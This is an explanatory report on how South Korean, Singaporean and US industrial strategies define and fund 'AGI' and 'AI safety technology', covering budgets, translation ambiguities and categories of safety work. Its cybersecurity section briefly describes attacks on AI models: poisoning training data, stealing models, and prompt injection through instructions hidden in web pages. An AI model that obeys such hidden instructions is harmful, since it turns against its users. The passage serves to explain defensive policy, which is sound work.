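# Artificial general intelligence and AI safety in national industrial strategies: what governments promise and what they fund

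## South Korea's 2024 chip plan and the terms needed to read it

The AI-Semiconductor Initiative is a South Korean government plan to develop artificial intelligence and the chips that run it. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced it on 9 April 2024, at a meeting with ministers and the heads of the country's main chip companies. According to Asia Business Daily, Yoon promised 9.4 trillion won for AI and AI chips by 2027 and a separate fund of 1.4 trillion won for AI chip companies; Reuters put the larger sum at $6.94 billion. The aim was to make South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI. On 25 April the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology (PACST), the country's highest body for science policy, approved a detailed version that lists nine fields of technology. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most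 intellectual work. The third is AI safety technology, the official label for technical work meant to prevent harm from AI.

Plans like this one are part of industrial strategy, in which a government picks certain industries and builds them up with public money, rules and purchases. South Korea has done this for decades. *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), from the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, cites as precedents the Gyeongbu Expressway, the turn to heavy and chemical industry, and the high-speed telecommunications network. It is much harder to tell what a ministry has bought when it has paid for AGI or AI safety than when it has paid for a motorway. The Korean plan combines the two, and its full text, 관계부처 합동's *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024) (the author's name means "the relevant ministries jointly"), cites the American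 AI research strategy of May 2023 as already covering AGI along with AI ethics and safety.

The plan was urgent because semiconductors made up 19% of South Korean exports when Yoon spoke, and the United States, Japan and Europe were all building up their own supply chains. Yoon called the competition an "industrial war". South Korea is strong in memory chips, which store data, but has only a small share of the market for system semiconductors, which calculate and control. Yoon wanted to raise that share to 10% of the world market by 2030. The 622 trillion won also mentioned at the meeting is the total investment in a cluster of chip factories, not the plan's budget, which is far smaller. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix account for 482 trillion won of that investment, over more than twenty years, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI-Semiconductor Initiative' Promotion*.

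It is unclear how anyone would tell whether South Korea had reached the top three. The ministries cite an index by the British outlet Tortoise Media that ranked the country sixth in 2023. They also cite an estimate that put Korean AI technology at 88.9% of the American level in 2022, down from 89.1% the year before. The target date is 2030 in the English summary from the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Leap to Global Top 3 in AI—Semiconductor, Advanced Biotechnology & Quantum Technology* (2024), but 2027 in Asia Business Daily's report of the same decision, *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June*. After Yoon left office in 2025, a successor committee kept the goal as the national vision in the AI action plan of February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

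### The nine fields

PACST's one-page chart of the nine fields lists three items under next-generation AGI. Multimodal AGI takes in images and video as well as text. Data-centric AGI improves through better training data rather than better code. Causal AI learns cause and effect, whereas an ordinary model learns only which things tend to occur together. In the longer text, the ministries set a target of intelligence at or above that of the top 50% of skilled adults. They plan to start research in 2025, run a large programme from 2026 to 2030, and begin trials in care robots and "digital humans" in 2027.

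The second field is light and low-power AI. Large models are expensive to train and run, and American companies can outspend anyone on them. The ministries want a model that is a tenth the size of a very large one, uses half the power and keeps at least 98% of the performance. This means cutting the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from tens of billions to a few billion. A model that small could run inside a phone or a car, which Korean manufacturers already sell.

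The council's chart lists four items under AI safety, the third field: explainable AI (which shows how a model arrived at a result), the removal of bias, AI and cybersecurity, and the detection of deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound). The presidential office described the field as technologies that "enable coexistence between AI and humanity". The joint ministries also list alignment, which is not on the chart. They describe it as technology that lets people control and adjust what an AI system does, and they want it by 2027.

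The other six fields cover hardware and the software that runs it. AI models do most of their calculating on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies first built GPUs to draw computer graphics, but the same design also suits AI calculations. A GPU has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory chips, and it can often calculate faster than the numbers arrive. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by stacking memory chips right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. South Korea is extremely good at making HBM, and the ministries credit Korean industry with having developed it first.

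The fourth field, memory innovation, would go further with processing-in-memory (PIM), which puts small calculating circuits inside the memory chip so that less data has to travel. The ministries want PIM in DRAM, the working memory of phones and servers, and in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A PIM chip built on commercial memory is due by 2028.

The fifth item is a Korean AI processor called K-AP. Most of the effort goes into neural processing units (NPUs), chips with circuits specialised for the calculations in AI models. An NPU can do fewer kinds of work than a GPU but should use less electricity. The ministries also hope to be first in the world to sell neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the structure of a brain. As evidence, they cite a chip from the Korean university KAIST that ran the language model GPT-2 on 1/625 of the power of an Nvidia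 A100, a widely used GPU. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was tiny by 2024 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how the chip would cope with a current model.

The sixth field, new devices and advanced packaging, is closer to manufacturing. The devices are new kinds of memory cell and transistor. Factories seldom adopt the ones that university laboratories keep producing, so the ministries want a facility where researchers can try a device in a realistic production process. Packaging joins several chips into one component. It has become more important as engineers run out of ways to shrink circuits, and HBM would be impossible without it.

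The seventh field is AI supercomputing. Its main project, K-Cloud 2.0, would fill data centres with Korean AI chips, starting with NPUs and moving on to PIM. The ministries want these data centres to run models on a tenth of the energy used by the best GPU data centres and to train them twice as efficiently. They also want to raise the Korean share of the core technology from 1% to 20%. The eighth field is on-device AI, which runs on a product without calling a data centre. The products listed include cars, care robots, drones, home appliances, security cameras and military equipment.

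The ninth field, open architecture and software, may decide whether the chips sell. Programmers write for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, and a rival chip needs its own compilers and libraries before anyone can use it. According to the ministries, Nvidia had 80% of the market for GPUs in AI servers in 2022, and the American company AMD had the rest.

### Why a chip exporter wants its own models

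The nine fields roughly follow the path by which AI reaches a user. One company designs a chip, another manufactures it, and someone joins it to memory. Data centres install the finished chips by the thousand. Developers train models in these data centres, which they rent or own. Training means adjusting a model's parameters on large amounts of data, and running the trained model is called inference. Application companies then build the model into paid products, such as call-centre assistants. Training needs the most powerful chips available, but inference can run on less powerful ones. Asia Business Daily's *Two-Track Strategy* (2026) describes a policy that aims Korean NPUs at inference first while the country keeps buying Nvidia's GPUs.

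South Korea has at least one company at each stage. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory, Rebellions and FuriosaAI design NPUs, and Naver runs data centres and trains models. The joint ministries argue that only the United States, China and South Korea have the complete set, from chips and cloud services to models and customers. This count is generous, because a country can have a company at every stage and still depend on Nvidia, as the ministries' own market figures show.

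Still, one argument for including models in a chip plan is that their developers could be the chips' first customers. If a start-up designs a good NPU, potential buyers must adapt their CUDA software and test it on a chip that few others use, from a supplier that may not exist in three years. A foreign model developer has little reason to do this, but a Korean one might, particularly if the government pays for part of the work. Once a well-known model runs on the chip, the next buyer takes less of a risk. *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a February plan to strengthen national AI capacity, makes this link explicit by calling for Korean chips and models to be spread as a package to create large-scale demand.

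By mid-2026, the technology company Samsung SDS was offering customers a subscription to FuriosaAI's NPUs with Exaone, a model by LG's research institute, already running on them (Asia Business Daily, *Domestic AI Semiconductors Enter Full-Scale Mass Production and Commercialization*). SK Telecom had put Rebellions' chips into a data centre that it says can handle 50 million AI requests a day. The government also wants to spend 20 billion won in 2027 on fitting Korean NPUs to AI models and services (Financial News, 2026).

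The argument works much better for NPUs than for memory, which is where the export money is. According to the same account of Korean AI chips entering production, their foreign contracts total a little over $30 million. South Korea exported $62.98 billion worth of semiconductors in November 2026 alone, 51.8% of its total exports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* (2026). The trade ministry attributed this to high-bandwidth memory, data-centre storage and higher memory prices. Foreign data centres buy Korean memory whether or not Korea has its own language model. Domestic models can help the country expand into NPUs, where it is weak. That is a reasonable goal for a government, but the size of the memory industry is no evidence that the new NPU industry will succeed.

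### What a government can do with its money

Headline sums in industrial strategies combine measures that cost the state very different amounts. A research grant is the simplest case, because the state does not get the money back. The April 2024 plan includes grants of about 2 billion won each for promising chip designers to do research they propose themselves.

A tax credit lets a company subtract a percentage of its spending from its tax bill, so the state collects less tax but pays nothing out. South Korea's credit for investment in strategic technologies rose to 25% in April 2024. Under the February 2025 plan, AI would join the list of strategic technologies, with credits of 30–50% for research and 15–35% for investment. Such credits mostly help companies with taxable profits, so they do more for Samsung than for a start-up that is losing money.

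The largest figures come from loans. In May 2024 Yoon presented a 26 trillion won package for the chip industry, of which 17 trillion was low-interest lending, according to Daum News' *Yoon unveils $19 bn support program for chip industry* (2024). Borrowers have to repay that money, so their gain is the interest they save. In July 2024 the state-owned Korea Development Bank offered AI companies 3 trillion won of loans at up to 1.2 percentage points below its normal rate, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Policy Finance Support Worth KRW3.5 Trillion Planned to Promote AI Development* (2024). If every borrower got the full reduction, they would save a total of 36 billion won a year, or about one won for every 83 announced. Cheap credit can be worth more than this to a company that no private bank would lend to. Loan guarantees, which the April plan also includes, cost the state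 money only when a borrower fails to repay.

An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, directly or through a fund. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Development Bank Announces Investment Program for Semiconductor Ecosystem Fund* (2025) describes how the development bank and a partner institution choose private asset managers for the fund that supports the semiconductor industry. The state can profit if the companies do well, but how much it loses if they do badly depends largely on which investors absorb losses first. South Korea's later National Growth Fund, worth 150 trillion won over five years, has 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget that absorbs losses before other investors do, which is meant to attract private money. The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) divides the total into 15 trillion won of direct stakes,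 35 trillion through other funds, 50 trillion for infrastructure and 50 trillion in loans.

The joint ministries also plan to support Korean AI chips through government purchasing. They would give the chips the status of "innovative products", a category that must make up at least 1% of public bodies' purchases. Officials who buy such a product are not held responsible if it performs poorly, which removes one good reason to stay with Nvidia. Specifications for government computer systems would list Korean chips of equal performance alongside GPUs.

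Finally, the state can build or co-finance a computing centre and share out time on it. University groups and small companies that could never afford thousands of GPUs can then train models there. The February 2025 plan called for a national AI computing centre, with 10,000 advanced GPUs in place by the end of that year and Korean chips making up half of the centre's AI semiconductors by 2030. The aims of building models and selling chips can conflict here. Researchers who want to catch up with the best models will ask for the best chips, which are usually Nvidia's, while a Korean chip start-up needs the centre to buy its chips instead.

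### What the plan leaves open

Yoon's 9.4 trillion won was a commitment, or public promise of support, not an appropriation, which is money that a legislature has voted for a stated purpose in a given year. The two can differ considerably, even for the most concrete parts of the plan. In April 2024 the ministries estimated that the K-Cloud chip programme and a packaging programme would together cost about 1.5 trillion won, with 1.2 trillion from the state. In June the combined figure was 677.5 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Semiconductor 'De-NVIDIA' and Advanced Packaging Development*.

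In the April text, the ministries gave no funding figure for AGI or AI safety. They set 2025 as the starting year for both and made the science ministry responsible. A figure for AGI research, 1 trillion won, did not follow until February 2025.

That figure is hard to judge without knowing what the money is for. Research on causal AI might lead towards a system that outperforms half of all skilled adults, or only to a somewhat better image classifier, and a ministry could classify both under AGI. A deepfake detector and a method for keeping control of a highly capable system both count as safety technology, though a country could have an excellent detector and no such method. It also matters whether the National Assembly approves the money, and whether it is spent on researchers, GPUs or chip factories that South Korea would have wanted anyway.

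## What governments mean by artificial general intelligence

South Korea's 1 trillion won for AGI research has a narrower purpose than the name suggests. *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* puts the money under long-term work on new basic technologies that go beyond large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The plan's attempt to catch up with OpenAI is a separate short-term project, "World Best LLM", to build a language model that can compete with the best in the world. OpenAI itself has mostly tried to reach AGI by improving its language models.

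Officials use "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms in at least four ways. They may mean AI that is as capable as people (human-level AI), whatever comes after today's models (next-generation AI), or one model with many uses (general-purpose AI). Sometimes the term is little more than a slogan for national ambition. A single document can mix several of these meanings.

### Human-level AI and next-generation AI

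Researchers usually use "AGI" to mean something close to human-level AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". "Cognitive" excludes physical jobs such as plumbing, and "most" allows for a system that is still bad at some things. Governments tend to be vaguer. The paper quotes the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, which describes a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". This could mean the capabilities of an average person or a Nobel laureate, on a few dozen tasks or nearly all of them.

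In 2024, South Korea's ministries set a more exact target: matching the top half of skilled adults. This resembles the level that Google DeepMind researchers called "Competent AGI" in a scale they published in 2023. In principle, one could test for it by giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a few hundred accountants, programmers and lawyers. But the ministries would still have to choose the tasks, and a model that beats the median accountant at tax questions may not be able to run an accountant's office for a month. Daum's *Korea reveals AI, bio, quantum tech roadmap* describes the aim of the same research field as AI "capable of human-like thought", which is a different goal because a system can do a job as well as a person without thinking like one.

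The 1 trillion won is for next-generation AI, meaning AI that overcomes some limitation of the models now on sale or works by a different method. President Yoon made a similar promise in April 2024, of "overcoming the limitations of existing generative AI" (AI that produces text, images or sound), according to Asia Business Daily.

This meaning changes whenever a company releases a better model. The goals of the 2024 plan included multimodal AGI, with research due to start in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, 18 days after the presidential science council approved the plan. Few people concluded that AGI had arrived. By late 2025, Negele and colleagues described frontier systems (the most capable of their time) as generally multimodal. If a ministry defines AGI by what current products lack, a foreign company may be selling the missing capability before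 the ministry's own programme begins.

### General-purpose AI and the translation problem

General-purpose AI is a legal category in the European Union, with a much lower bar than AGI. In the AI Act of 2024, EU lawmakers defined a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without comparing it with human ability. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission used 10²³ calculations during training as a rough sign that a model qualifies. OpenAI used about three times that many to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which struggled to rhyme or multiply three-digit numbers, according to Negele and colleagues. A model like GPT-3 could therefore count as general-purpose AI under EU law, although it is clearly not AGI. The Act also requires developers to meet obligations such as documenting their models, but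 it provides no funding. It is therefore not evidence that the EU is trying to build AGI.

In English, the word "purpose" helps to distinguish general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence. The usual Korean term for AGI, *beomyong* AI (범용인공지능), does not make this distinction, because *beomyong* means "for general use" and does not refer to human ability. A translator who finds the term in a speech has to decide whether the speaker means a machine that rivals people or a model with many applications. A speaker who has not thought about the difference may not mean either one in particular.

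Two English reports of Yoon's speech of 9 April 2024 describe the same pledge differently. In Asia Business Daily's version, produced with the help of an AI translation service, Yoon promises "next-generation general-purpose AI core technologies and AI safety technologies". Reuters reported a pledge to promote "next-generation artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and safety technologies that go beyond existing models. Someone who read only the first report might think Yoon wanted a better chatbot, while someone who read only the second might think South Korea had joined a race to build a machine as clever as a person.

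Reuters had the official label right. PACST's Korean chart of the plan labels the field 차세대 범용AI(AGI), so the council had AGI in mind, at least by name. Asia Business Daily kept both terms when it reported the council's decision later that month, calling the field "next-generation general-purpose AI (AGI)". Research on multimodal models, better training data and causal AI could help make an ordinary general-purpose model more useful, so "general-purpose AI" may give a foreign reader a fairer idea of most of the work. But the target of matching half of all skilled adults only makes sense for human-level AI. The translators disagreed partly because the plan combines general-purpose research with a human-level target.

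Chinese has the same ambiguity. *Tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "in common use". *Tongyong* AI (通用人工智能) is the standard term for AGI, but Chinese translators also commonly use it to translate the EU's term "general-purpose AI".

This makes one of the best-known official statements on AGI hard to interpret. On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI (要重视通用人工智能发展), for an environment that encourages innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. The sentence comes straight after one about electric cars and charging points, in a passage on industries to promote. It could reflect a wish for Chinese versions of ChatGPT just as well as a decision to pursue AGI, though English-language commentators often cite it as proof of the latter.

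A month later, the city of Beijing published 21 measures on *tongyong* AI that use the term in both senses. Officials wrote of a technical system for "large models and other" *tongyong* AI (大模型等通用人工智能技术体系), so the term included models that already existed. They also called for new paths to *tongyong* AI through robots, general-purpose agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and computing that imitates the brain. Here they probably meant AGI, since they were seeking ways to reach something that did not yet exist. Much of the rest concerns computing power, data and applications, which a city would want under either meaning.

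### Singapore's research plan

Singapore's government does not seem to have promised AGI, though at least one news site reported that it had. On 24 January 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced more than S$1 billion for AI research from 2025 to 2030. Reuters' *Singapore to invest over $779 million in public AI research through 2030* (2026) calls this "public artificial intelligence research". The next day the news site 961today, crediting Reuters, published *Singapore* (2026), which reports an investment in "artificial general intelligence research".

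The mistake may have come from translating the Reuters story into Arabic and back into English. The 961 in 961today is Lebanon's dialling code, and the Arabic word *ʿāmm* means both "public" and "general", so public AI research could easily have become general AI research. Other differences in wording fit this guess. Reuters wrote of strengthening "the nation's capabilities", and 961today of enhancing "the country's potential".

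The ministry's own announcement, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026), does not mention AGI. It divides the plan into fundamental research, applied research and talent. General-purpose AI is one of four examples of priority areas for the fundamental research, which would take place in new centres of excellence. The other three are responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and emerging AI methodologies. "Emerging AI methodologies" could cover next-generation AI, but the phrase is too broad to tell.

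The minister, Josephine Teo, spent far more time on efficiency in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026). Teo said that Singapore already has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in its region, will allow up to 50% more capacity, and has promised net-zero emissions by 2050. Research on chips, models and applications that use less energy would ease the conflict between this expansion and the emissions target. Teo compared it with the decades of research that taught Singapore to reuse its waste water. The applied part of the plan is for researchers who know both AI and another field, such as health or manufacturing. The talent part ranges from training for school olympiads to visiting professorships. Teo did not mention general-purpose AI or AGI.

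Nobody can work out from public figures how much money will go to general-purpose AI. When the member of parliament He Ting Ru asked how the government would divide the money among the three parts, MDDI (2026) answered that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", explaining that this lets it respond to new needs. This flexibility is reasonable, since no one can predict in 2026 which research will look promising in 2029. But without published allocations, people outside the government cannot check whether a given priority got any money.

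### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies may leave existing regulations, contracts and grants as they are.

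For now, Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section defines it roughly as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve objectives that people have set. The definition is broad enough to include a federal agency's spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far better than the best people in nearly every field.

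The term is a slogan here, expressing ambition without requiring the technology to have any particular ability. The reason given in the order is that the new name better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI. Hindustan Times gives a more practical reason, that AI had become unpopular, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of people said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Such opposition is an obstacle for a government that wants companies to build data centres, but changing the name does not fund their construction.

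The order assigns no money to research, chips or companies. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in such orders. The only expense it assigns is the cost of publishing the order, which the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy must pay.

A later change to the definition could matter more. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described at the start of the order. The present definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to CounselStack's online edition of the law, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that only Congress can change the statute and that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. If Congress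 adopted a definition that only very capable systems could meet, some work that now counts as AI research might no longer qualify for programmes that rely on the statutory definition.

After the November midterm elections, Trump also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would require companies to use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

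Less than a week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used almost the same word in bills to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that they define it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bills have not become law, but people could go to prison under them, so the sponsors had to define what they were banning, whereas Trump could change a name without defining the term.

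South Korea has declined to follow the American push to replace the term "AI". "There has been no consideration at our level of using such terminology," a science ministry official told Lee (2026), in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*. Earlier that day, 6 October, the science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had used the term "SI" before the National Assembly to describe American efforts. Bae told lawmakers that the American push reflected ambitions several times greater than South Korea's initial targets, and gave it as one reason for starting a new state-backed project to build a frontier model. If Bae meant this literally, an American order that carried no research funding helped justify public spending in Seoul. But he had other reasons too, and ministers often cite foreign rivals to justify projects they already want.

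### South Korea's "AGI era"

On 27 August 2026, the Korean science ministry held a meeting in Seoul on "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era", the second in a series on how science and AI will change society. Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming*, an automatically translated account, notes that AGI has no globally agreed definition but is commonly understood as AI with general intelligence above human levels across diverse fields. This is a much higher bar than the one in the 2024 plan.

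Money Today contrasts AGI with current systems that excel only in specific domains. That description fit AI in 2015, when one program played Go and another recognised faces, but in 2026 a single model can write software, translate contracts and solve physics problems. Current models still have weaknesses, but they are no longer specialists in this sense, so a definition of AGI that relies on the contrast will not help an official decide whether AGI has arrived.

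The minister spoke confidently about AGI despite the lack of a definition. According to *배경훈 부총리 "AGI 시대는 예정된 미래"* (남, 2026), a report by the technology site ZDNet Korea, Bae said that the AGI era was only a matter of time and that the country should start preparing its technology, infrastructure and institutions. His examples of what the government was already doing involved semiconductors and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. He talked about choosing sites and finding electricity and water for them. This work is sensible, but South Korea would want it even if no one ever built AGI.

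Three speakers gave presentations. A professor from KAIST's AI graduate school recommended more computing power, more data and more post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, as ways to get top-tier AI models. He also wanted public bodies to use Korean models so that their data could improve the next version. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, argued for agreeing in advance on rules for who pays the costs of AI development, who is responsible for it and who benefits. Lee Min-ho of Yonsei University's medical school discussed jobs, health care and education, and urged the government to protect employment for young people.

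The two professors who spoke about society did not need an exact definition of AGI. Young people can lose jobs to AI that falls well short of human level, and a government can prepare for that without deciding what to call it. The definition matters more for the KAIST proposal, which is about what to build. KAIST essentially proposes to build better language models, while in February 2025 the government had listed AGI research as the way to get beyond them. The two positions could both have been reasonable at the time, since language models improved a great deal in those eighteen months and that justified more optimism about them. But a lawmaker who approved money for AGI in the earlier sense would be surprised to learn that it was being spent on post-training.

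### What each meaning would buy

If the Korean science ministry had to spend the 1 trillion won on human-level AI, it would probably have to give most of the money to one or two teams. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs working together, and a hundred small grants could not pay for that. The ministry would also need some way to compare the resulting AI with people at work, and it would be fairly obvious if the team fell short.

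Next-generation AI calls for nearly the opposite. The ministry could pay dozens of university groups to try different ideas on modest computers, and expect most to fail. Governments often fund basic research like this, and a single new method that worked could be worth more than the whole budget. But almost any competent paper on causal reasoning would count as progress towards AGI, so it would be very hard to say that the programme had failed.

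If AGI means general-purpose AI, the ministry would want a model that Korean hospitals, banks and public offices use. The model would not need to be the best in the world, and its developers could even start from one that another company lets anyone download and modify. The ministry would spend much of the money on Korean data, adapting the model to particular jobs, and running it. The obvious measure of success is the number of users who stay once the subsidy ends. Finally, if AGI is only a slogan, the ministry could spend the money on almost anything.

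The differences also make comparisons between countries unreliable. At the exchange rate Reuters used in April 2024, South Korea's 1 trillion won for AGI research is about $740 million. Singapore's research plan is worth about $779 million. A table of national AGI spending compiled from news reports would put Singapore slightly ahead of South Korea if it relied on 961today, although Singapore's money is for things like energy-efficient models, applied research and scholarships.

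## What governments mean by AI safety technology

"AI safety" covers an even wider range of work than "AGI", but its parts are easier to tell apart because each addresses a different harm. Officials use the term, or related terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "AI security", for at least five kinds of work. Defence against misuse protects people from criminals who use AI, for example to fake a voice. Cybersecurity protects computer systems, including AI systems, from attackers. Work on trustworthiness makes ordinary AI products more accurate, fairer and easier to explain. Testing for dangerous abilities measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

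The four safety items on PACST's 2024 chart cover only misuse (deepfake detection), cybersecurity, and trustworthiness (explainable AI and the removal of bias). The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. Its summary in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*) includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, safeguards against deepfakes, evaluations (tests of AI systems), and interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its output).

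### Defence against misuse

A fraudster can use AI to copy someone's voice from a short recording, then phone that person's parents to ask for money. A teenager can use it to make a sexual video of a classmate. In cases like these, the AI does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intentions. Research on misuse produces detectors, warning systems and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Banks, telephone companies, social media platforms and the police have reasons to buy them.

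In February 2026, South Korea's science ministry (과학기술정보통신부) and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) offered 2.7 billion won for a single project on such a detector, which had to detect deepfakes on a device such as a phone, without help from a data centre. Their call for proposals, *2026년 AI 역기능 대응 기술 실증‧확산사업(R&D연계형) 공고* (2026), required applicants to build on technology from earlier government research that already worked as a prototype. Applicants also needed an organisation, such as a bank, telephone company or platform, that would try the detector in its real service. A small company had to cover at least a quarter of the cost, though it could contribute most of its share in kind, for instance as its researchers' time. The project had to finish by 18 December, about nine months after its planned start.

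The ministry calls the problems behind this programme the "adverse functions" of AI, and gives deepfakes, voice phishing (fraud by telephone), copyright infringement and algorithmic bias as examples. Bias differs from the other three because a biased model can harm people without anyone misusing it. KISA's contact address for the project begins with "aisafe", so its officials evidently regard all these problems as matters of AI safety.

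The action plan for 2026–2028 is far more ambitious. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) aims to bring the country close to "zero AI crime" and complete recovery for victims within five years. By the end of 2026, telephone companies, banks and platforms are supposed to have a shared network that blocks AI crimes as they happen. Victims would be able to report crimes and get legal and psychological help through a single service. The committee also wants banks' fraud-detection systems to use telephone companies' data on voice phishing.

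### Cybersecurity

Engineers can protect AI systems from attack, or use AI to protect other systems. An attacker may poison a model's training data, steal the model, or hide instructions in a web page that the model reads and follows (prompt injection). Defenders can use a model to search software for flaws or check network records for signs of an intruder. Such projects produce scanners, monitoring services and repaired software, which nearly every large organisation needs.

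The strategy committee makes detailed proposals here, some of which have little to do with AI. It complains that even companies with security certificates get hacked, and that many keep quiet about it, partly because fines can reach 100 billion won. It wants to let well-meaning hackers look for security flaws legally, starting with a pilot in 2026.

Its main AI project is a Korean language model for cybersecurity, partly so that officials would not have to send sensitive threat information to a foreign company's model. Government networks would get AI that flags unusual activity. Records of unfamiliar attacks would then be used to train the language model, which should help it recognise the next one. Korean security companies could build their own products on the model.

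In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said developers could build such a model quickly by training South Korea's existing models further on security data and examples of vulnerabilities (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). The result should be able to find a wide range of flaws. Public bodies would use it first, before the end of the year, and the government would then consider offering it to companies. On 1 September the cabinet included 70 billion won for a Korean AI security model in its 2027 budget proposal (Financial News, 2026, *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI*). That is about 26 times the grant for the deepfake detector, but less than 2% of the 3.9 trillion won for GPUs in the same proposal.

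The committee's research target involves far more money. It wants spending on next-generation security technology to rise to about 3% of the research budget by the end of 2030. The Korea Times' *Science ministry seeks nearly $2.2 bil. in ICT research budget next year* (2026) puts the proposed research budget for 2027 at 39.5 trillion won. Three per cent of that would be almost 1.2 trillion won a year, more than the total the government announced for AGI research in 2025. The 2027 proposal includes 169.1 billion won, or about 0.4%, for cybersecurity-related research under the heading of sovereign AI (AI that a country can control without foreign suppliers). Other programmes may also include security research, so reaching the target might not require a sevenfold increase in spending.

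Not all of the 3% would go to AI, because the category also includes new forms of encryption that a quantum computer should be unable to break. The AI items include "red teams" that attack a system to find its weak points, "blue teams" that defend it, and a list of components for each AI system.

### Trustworthiness

A bank's model may reject a loan application without giving a reason, or a hospital's model may work worse for women than for men. These systems are not good enough for the job, even though nobody has attacked or misused them. Work on trustworthiness produces explanations, tests for bias, guidelines and certificates. The usual buyer is a company that sells AI to hospitals, banks or schools and has to satisfy a regulator or a worried customer.

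A government can create this market, as the strategy committee proposes to do for Korean schools. An "EduAI Safety Seal" would cover bias, invented answers and the protection of children's data, among other things. Schools could adopt only services that had earned the seal, and the best of these would also go into the state's purchasing catalogue. Companies that wanted to sell AI to schools would then have a strong reason to pay for help with bias and accuracy.

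In its chapter on regulation, however, the committee wants to reduce the law's demands. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the committee had first considered asking for a delay. It settled for rule changes that would ease the duties of companies that use AI, cut paperwork and keep general-purpose models out of the "high-impact" category, which carries extra obligations. These changes would give companies fewer reasons to buy compliance tools. One proposed amendment could strengthen protection, though, by extending the law's safeguards beyond "users" to other people an AI system affects, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's model.

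American officials also use government purchases to promote trustworthy AI, but they define trustworthy differently. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, summarises the White House plan and its accompanying orders. The White House recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. On the same day, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can satisfy the neutrality requirement by publishing certain information about their models, such as test results. South Korea's science ministry, by contrast, pays companies to solve problems that include algorithmic bias.

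### Testing for dangerous abilities

A model that answers chemistry questions well may also be able to guide someone through making a nerve agent. To find out, testers can give it parts of a dangerous task and compare its answers with those of experts, or measure how much further a beginner gets with the model's help. This work produces a set of tests and a report, which improve safety only if someone acts on the results, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back the model. AI developers and governments need such tests, but few others would pay for them.

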